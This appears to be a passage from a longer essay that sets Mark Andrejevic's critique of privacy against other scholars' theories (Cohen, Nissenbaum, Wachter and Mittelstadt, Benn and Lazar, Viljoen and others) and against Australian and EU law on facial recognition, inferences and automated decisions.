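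Andrejevic worries that organisations will act as if they could capture everything, which he thinks is impossible, and treat each failed prediction as a reason to collect more data. Much of his evidence consists of patents, promotional stories and forecasts, which show what companies hope to do. In practice, people hinder these plans. *Automation* (van Toorn, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024), an essay Andrejevic co-wrote, defines automation as the use of technology to perform tasks without human intervention. By this standard, the British police systems that Andrejevic and colleagues discuss were only partly automated, because officers gave their own knowledge and expertise more weight than the systems' output.

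### What he would regulate besides collection

*The Big Data Divide* concludes that the reach and opacity of social sorting need to be limited, but does not draft a law to do it. Andrejevic is more specific about facial recognition in *Australians like facial recognition for ID* (2024), which reports a survey of more than 2,000 people whose answers depended heavily on what the technology was for. While 57% supported it for access to government services and 75.2% for identifying criminal suspects, 60% did not support using it to track workers' locations. All three uses involve collecting an image of someone's face, so a law that regulated only collection would not reflect the distinction respondents made.

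Andrejevic calls for better public education and dedicated legislation to reduce the risk of an "automated surveillance society". He describes notification and consent as crucial to survey respondents, 90% of whom wanted to know when and where anyone was using facial recognition on them. *Australian public attitudes to facial recognition technology*, Smith, O'Malley and O'Neill's report on the same survey, recommends opt-in consent before an organisation puts personal data to a secondary use. It also recommends a national register where organisations would disclose and justify each use of the technology, and an independent body to ensure that the products work.

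Rules on how companies use data would still leave them in control of the services people depend on. In a 2013 article, *Public Service Media Utilities*, Andrejevic therefore proposes treating search engines and social networks as public goods and creating public alternatives to the commercial ones. People could then look up a medical symptom without accepting an advertising company's terms, much as they can watch a public broadcaster without commercials.

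A public search engine would suit this purpose better than a public social network, because people can switch search engines on their own but need their friends to switch social networks with them. Either service could still keep records and draw inferences from them, and the state might find it easier to demand records from a public body. Andrejevic notes that governments already use commercial databases, and predictive policing is a public use of data. A publicly owned service would therefore still need limits on what its operator may record and who may see it.

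### How current law treats inferences and automated decisions

Australian law already treats some inferences as collection. The law firm Hamilton Locke explains in *Facial recognition technology* that an organisation that generates new sensitive information about someone has collected it, and generally needs that person's consent. Sensitive information includes health information and the biometric templates that facial recognition systems make from photographs. If Ruth's smoking score counted as health information, the supermarket would probably have needed her consent to create it. The rule would not help the job applicant, because a prediction that she will soon change jobs is not sensitive information.

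Whether data collection is lawful can also depend on its purpose. The hardware chain Bunnings used facial recognition in 62 stores between 2018 and 2021, and Australia's privacy commissioner found in 2024 that the company had broken privacy law. A tribunal partly overturned this finding in 2026. According to Kennedys' *Facial recognition and privacy law in Australia*, businesses can lawfully use the technology after the decision if they have an appropriate purpose and adequate compliance measures.

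A new duty to disclose automated decisions starts on 10 December 2026. The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) explains that it applies when three conditions hold:

- An organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it.
- The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.
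- The program uses personal information about that person.

The organisation must then state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information such programs use and what kinds of decisions they make or help to make. The duty also covers new decisions based on data the organisation collected before the duty began, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *automated decision making transparency under the privacy act*. It is less clear how far the duty applies to marketing, because the OAIC lists personalised pricing and a discriminatory targeted job advertisement among its borderline cases.

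Other laws go further. Since 1 July 2026, organisations covered by Western Australia's privacy act have had to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain on request how the system works, and let them ask for a human to intervene. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The ruling brings at least some inferences under the EU's restrictions on automated decisions, even when another company acts on those inferences.

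The Australian federal duty gives people no right to be notified individually, to receive an explanation or to challenge a decision. If an employer's software rejected a job applicant, she might read in the privacy policy that the employer screens applications automatically and uses information about applicants' devices, but she would not find out that her browser had counted against her.

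## How have privacy scholars answered?

Privacy scholars who cite Andrejevic by name mostly do so to support their own arguments. Cohen, in *What Privacy Is For* (2013), quotes his complaint that criticising surveillance as an invasion of privacy "does not do justice to the productive character of consumer surveillance". Benn and Lazar, in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2021), cite him in two footnotes, agreeing both times. Mark Burdon, who wrote about the sensor society with Andrejevic, has since tried to rebuild privacy law around similar worries.

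Other scholars took up the same problems independently and were not replying to Andrejevic. In *In Defense of Privacy*, the political scientist Colin Bennett (2011) answers surveillance researchers as a group. Helen Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* extends a theory of privacy that she had published years before Andrejevic objected to it. In *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation*, Yang and Yan (2026) compare how several countries understand data protection law. Salomé Viljoen, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt also write about the law of data.

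### Privacy and democracy

Cohen argues that people form their views gradually, under the influence of those around them, and need "breathing room" to try out ideas and to decide how much of themselves to show to whom. In her view, nobody resembles the adult assumed by one common defence of privacy, who already knows her own mind and wants to keep others out of it. Losing privacy may embarrass that adult, but she can still think and choose for herself, so privacy looks like something society can trade for convenience or security.

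Cohen thinks this is threatened by modulation, in which a company keeps adjusting what people see in response to what they do, under rules they don't control. A reader who clicks on stories that flatter her party gets more of them, and each click refines the next selection. In Cohen's view, this keeps people comfortable, while democracy needs citizens who are uncomfortable enough to want change. She therefore treats freedom from corporate and government surveillance as a structural condition of democratic citizenship.

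Cohen and Andrejevic agree that private companies hold much of this power and that notice and consent cannot restrain it. Users who tell a company more about exactly what they like only help it steer them more precisely. But Andrejevic asks who owns the infrastructure and who gains from it, while Cohen asks what kind of citizens it produces. Her proposed reforms would not change who owns it.

She would limit how finely public agencies tailor their decisions to individuals. An agency should not, for example, treat people's enrolment in Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, as a reason to monitor their food purchases in real time. She would also make companies disclose enough about their systems for the public to hold them to account. And she would preserve gaps between information systems, so that information about what people do in one setting does not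 automatically reach another. The supermarket could still have calculated Ruth's smoking score, but a gap between the supermarket and the life insurer would have kept that score from raising her premium.

Cohen's account of what modulation does to citizens is the weakest part of her case. She describes the effect without measuring it, and relies partly on the idea that personalised feeds enclose people in political "filter bubbles", which some researchers now doubt. Benn and Lazar review studies of targeted advertising and conclude that it is not especially effective on any one person. This evidence weakens Andrejevic's argument less, because he objects to the owners' control whether or not their attempts at manipulation succeed.

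Bennett defends privacy as it already exists in law and politics. He says surveillance researchers criticize it for being too narrow, too individualistic and too attached to rights, for overlooking social sorting, and for relying on metaphors of invasion and intrusion. He calls these criticisms important but says they often rest on faulty assumptions about how people now understand and govern privacy. Recent Australian law gives him some support, since the country's privacy regulator now deals with inferences and automated decisions as well as intrusions.

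The individualism charge was also out of date well before Andrejevic's 2009 essay. In *Legislating Privacy* (1995), Priscilla Regan argued that the individualistic idea of privacy had been a poor basis for policy, and that privacy has three kinds of social value. It has a common value because nearly everyone wants some of it, and a public value because democratic politics depends on it. It has a collective value because technology and markets make it hard for one person to keep a minimum of privacy unless everyone else has it too. Ruth's case illustrates this last point, since other people's answers exposed her.

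Regan also defended privacy in the published debate on Bennett's essay. Gilliom (2011), however, in *A Response to Bennett's 'In Defence of Privacy'*, wanted to do away with "the regime of privacy" but keep privacy itself as one part of the politics of surveillance, rather than as the "organizing matrix for the field".

Gilliom's position is close to Andrejevic's. Both would keep privacy, as Bennett would, but their difference from him affects which cases researchers notice. Someone who starts from power is more likely to see a problem in Appirio's software even when it exposes nobody's personal information.

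### Does the information belong in this setting?

Nissenbaum uses her theory of contextual integrity to judge whether information moves in a way that suits its setting. She describes each movement by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the principle under which it passes. When a patient tells her doctor that she smokes, she is both the subject and the sender, the doctor is the recipient, the information concerns her health, and the principle is confidentiality. If the doctor then sells the information to an insurer, the recipient and the principle change. The sale violates the norms of medicine, even if a form in the waiting room discloses it.

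Even a critical article, *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, describes contextual integrity as perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. The theory handles some of Andrejevic's cases better than notice and consent can. People tell their friends things as friends, so Appirio's search for sales leads would be objectionable even if the employee who installed the software had read all the terms.

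Andrejevic calls Nissenbaum's contextual view of privacy compelling, but he doubts that it can deal with data mining. People would have to develop norms for data that a company may later use far from the setting where it collected them, and in ways nobody can predict. The job applicant's browser is an example.

A defender of Nissenbaum can answer part of this by saying that a norm does not have to foresee every correlation. If an employer discovers that a candidate's choice of browser predicts job performance, people can ask then whether it is appropriate to consider in hiring, and many would say it is not. Andrejevic's objection still has force in practice, because people cannot judge the new use until they find out about it, and the employer has little reason to announce it.

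Norms are also easier to find in some settings than in others. Medicine has a fairly settled purpose, so people can tell when a use of medical information works against it. People use a social network for friendship, business, news and politics all at once, and its owner can redesign it at any time. If users get used to the new design, their expectations will partly reflect what the owner wanted.

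Nissenbaum has worked on inference herself. She compares data to a food chain, in which companies infer higher-order data, such as a person's state of health, from lower-order data, such as purchases. She asks whether the norms for the purchases are enough to govern the conclusion about health. She thinks contextual integrity can handle this question, but finds a harder one at the bottom of the chain, where mouse clicks, signals from motion detectors and bare GPS coordinates seem to mean nothing by themselves. Her norms depend on the type of information, so they do not apply to data without a meaning.

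Nissenbaum thus concedes something close to Andrejevic's point. But her concern is that nobody can say what kind of information a click is when companies collect it, whereas he worries about what they will do with it later.

Helen Nissenbaum also shares Andrejevic's doubts about consent. She and Solon Barocas argue in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014) that privacy protection had relied for forty years on informed consent and anonymisation, and that both have inherent limits. Anonymisation removes the link between data and a named person, but the marketer in Andrejevic's flossing example didn't need the person's name. On consent, Benn and Lazar cite Barocas and Nissenbaum's estimate that a model may need data from as little as 20% of a population to make predictions about the rest, though the share will vary from case to case.

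### Rebuilding privacy law

Burdon accepts that a law built on individual control cannot deal with homes and streets full of sensors. In his 2020 book on digital data collection and information privacy law, he argues that the law's main job should instead be to interrupt "modulated power". This power comes from what Cohen calls modulation, in which whoever collects data continuously can keep adjusting people's surroundings and options to influence what they do.

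Burdon's main example is the smart home. Suppose a thermostat, a speaker and a door lock send data to one company, which learns when a family sleeps, argues and goes out, and changes its offers and prices accordingly. Asking the family to approve each sensor would do little to protect it, since no single device reveals much. A law that followed Burdon's thinking might forbid the company from combining the three records, or from using them for pricing, even if the family agreed.

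Like Andrejevic, Burdon treats power as the problem, but he keeps privacy law as the remedy. This approach has the practical advantage of using statutes, regulators and courts that already exist. But interrupting a practice leaves the company with its sensors, so the regulator has to keep finding new practices to interrupt.

Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a more specific change in 2019. They found that European data protection law gives people much less control over what companies infer about them than over the data they provide. Their "right to reasonable inferences" would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations and are hard to verify, when an organisation uses them for important decisions. The organisation would have to justify three things in advance:

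- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision in question
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

People could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable.

This would have helped the job applicant far more than a notice would. Her prospective employer might well have shown a statistically reliable link between browsers and job performance, but it would also have had to explain why a browser is an acceptable basis for rejecting someone. Ruth's case is harder. An insurer could say that its estimate is right for 70% of shoppers like her, and a regulator would have to decide whether that is good enough, given that the other 30% do not smoke.

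Benn and Lazar deny that anyone has a basic claim against an inference from information that others hold legitimately. They argue that seeing a pattern and drawing a sound conclusion cannot be wrong in itself, although acting on the conclusion may be. Their disagreement with Wachter and Mittelstadt is smaller than it sounds, because the right that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose covers inferences that organisations use to make decisions. Andrejevic's cases also depend mostly on actions that follow the inference, such as rejecting an application, cancelling insurance or sending a police patrol.

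A company could meet all three of Wachter and Mittelstadt's requirements and still own the only platform where people in some trade can find work. The right Wachter and Mittelstadt propose would limit how that company sorts people, which Andrejevic also wants, but it would not give those workers any say over the platform's terms.

### What nobody can settle alone

Benn and Lazar come closest to Andrejevic's question about the terms of access. They study "automated influence", the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them with content meant to change their behaviour, as in advertising, search results and social media feeds. They consider three objections to it, based on privacy, exploitation and manipulation. For each, they compare a version about what a company does to one person with a structural version about the whole arrangement, and find that the structural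 version adds something crucial.

Benn and Lazar doubt that people have a natural right to sole control over records of ordinary clicks, because the user and the service produce those records together. They still think consent fails, for a reason that does not depend on a comparison with wage labour. Holding data back gains a user little when enough other people share theirs. Her only real choice is between submitting to profiling and giving up the internet. Benn and Lazar do not think that agreement under those conditions is morally effective.

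Benn and Lazar reject the claim that companies generally exploit individual users. They compare users' data to a priceless jigsaw puzzle whose pieces belong to millions of people, with many duplicates of each piece. A collector who buys a full set cheaply and then spends heavily on assembling it has not obviously cheated any one seller. As a group, however, users have given a few companies control over the "means of prediction", the data and systems that make forecasts possible. Benn and Lazar argue that if users could have bargained together, they would have demanded a larger share of the benefits and more of the control.

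This account of exploitation avoids some of Andrejevic's trouble with coercion. A pensioner who looks at photographs of his grandchildren on Facebook can belong to a group that got a bad deal even if he doesn't depend on the site or do anything like work there. But the argument relies on a bargain that never took place. Users want different things, and some might have been content with free services and no share in running them.

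The objection from manipulation changes in a similar way. An advertising campaign that changes the vote of one person in 200 has hardly any effect on the average voter, but in an electorate of a million it changes 5,000 votes, which may decide a close election. Benn and Lazar call this stochastic manipulation. They worry less about any single changed vote than about the few people who can exert this kind of influence.

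All three objections lead Benn and Lazar to what they call a crisis of legitimacy. Technology companies have power over whole populations, and their only claim to it is users' consent, which does not justify it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, executives at Apple and Google set the terms on which governments could use their companies' information about people's movements and contacts. Benn and Lazar object that elected officials should have made that decision, whatever the outcome. A strict defender of privacy might still be glad that the companies held back.

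They also show how privacy protection can add to the power that worries Andrejevic. A large platform could manage users' privacy settings and keep other companies away from their data while keeping almost unlimited access itself. Users would then have more privacy from most companies but depend more on the platform.

Benn and Lazar disagree with Andrejevic about remedies, though, and say that the only option less attractive than leaving this access with the technology companies would be giving national governments the same access. This is a serious warning for Andrejevic's proposal of public search engines and social networks, but it does not defeat the proposal if the services keep few records and are independent of ministers, as many public broadcasters are. Benn and Lazar end by calling for new forms of collective self-government, but do not offer a design of their own.

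Viljoen gives the fullest account of what such collective decisions would be about. In her relational theory of data governance, data create two kinds of relation. The vertical relation is between a person and the company that collects her data, such as Ruth and the supermarket. The horizontal relation is among people whom the data connect through some similarity, such as Ruth and the 100 shoppers whose habits match hers. Notice and consent deals only with the vertical relation, and so do proposals to pay people for their data. Even if the shoppers who disclosed that they smoked had read every notice and received a fair price, Ruth's premium would still have risen.

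Viljoen concludes that people should decide democratically which uses of data to allow, since no individual can speak for everyone whom the data affect. Benn and Lazar single out her work as an especially forceful case for a collective approach. Her argument supports Andrejevic's claim that more individual control would not be enough, but it doesn't depend on his claim that users resemble workers. It would also let a majority approve a use of data, perhaps for public health, over the objections of some of the people the data describe. Many defenders of privacy would resist this consequence.

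### Would dropping the word cost people their rights?

Yang and Yan want to separate data protection from privacy altogether. They describe privacy as a mainly prohibitive right that shields a limited zone of private life. They argue that data protection should work more like public utility regulation, with rules that make the whole system of data collection fair, transparent and accountable. They would shift the emphasis from individual control to the duties of institutions, strengthen independent regulators and involve the public in monitoring. They dispute that such rules hold back innovation. Their proposal is close to Andrejevic's concern with infrastructure, but they would regulate its owners, while he also wants public alternatives to them.

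Bennett's defence of privacy suggests a worry about abandoning it as a framework. People can already complain to privacy commissioners and sue under privacy laws. If critics persuade the public that privacy is the wrong idea, legislators may weaken those laws before passing anything better.

Yang and Yan give evidence that the language of privacy can also leave people without protection. Chinese courts have dismissed many data protection cases because the data had nothing to do with privacy, or because the people suing could not prove fault and causation, as a privacy claim requires. Some national courts in Europe declined to apply data protection rules where they saw no breach of privacy. If a company misuses records of someone's coffee and chewing gum purchases, that person may lose under a privacy test because the purchases are not very private.

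European history nevertheless suggests that the order of events matters. Until 2009, the main legal basis for data protection there was the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Lisbon Treaty then made a separate right to the protection of personal data legally binding. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation dropped explicit references to privacy from its aims only after this replacement was in place.

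Americans have no such replacement. Yang and Yan explain that privacy almost always loses in the United States when it conflicts with the constitutional protection of free expression, and that state laws rely heavily on notice and choice. Cohen is just as critical of the Federal Trade Commission, which has enforced privacy mainly through settlements negotiated with companies such as Google and Facebook. These protections are weak, but Americans who abandoned them today would have little else to rely on.

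The philosopher Firmin DeBrabander (2024) is more pessimistic about what people would be losing. He calls it "ridiculous" to suppose that consent can restore people's agency, because taking part in society requires exposing a great deal of data. That is a good argument against relying on consent, and Andrejevic would accept much of it. But many enforceable rights do not depend on consent. A right to see one's records, or a rule that a company may use data only for a stated purpose, can help people who had no real choice about handing over their data.

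Andrejevic does not ask anyone to give up privacy rights, so the worry about losing them applies more to critics who would replace privacy than to him. A legislature could keep its privacy act and add the law he wants, which would bar employers from using their staff's friendships without paying them.
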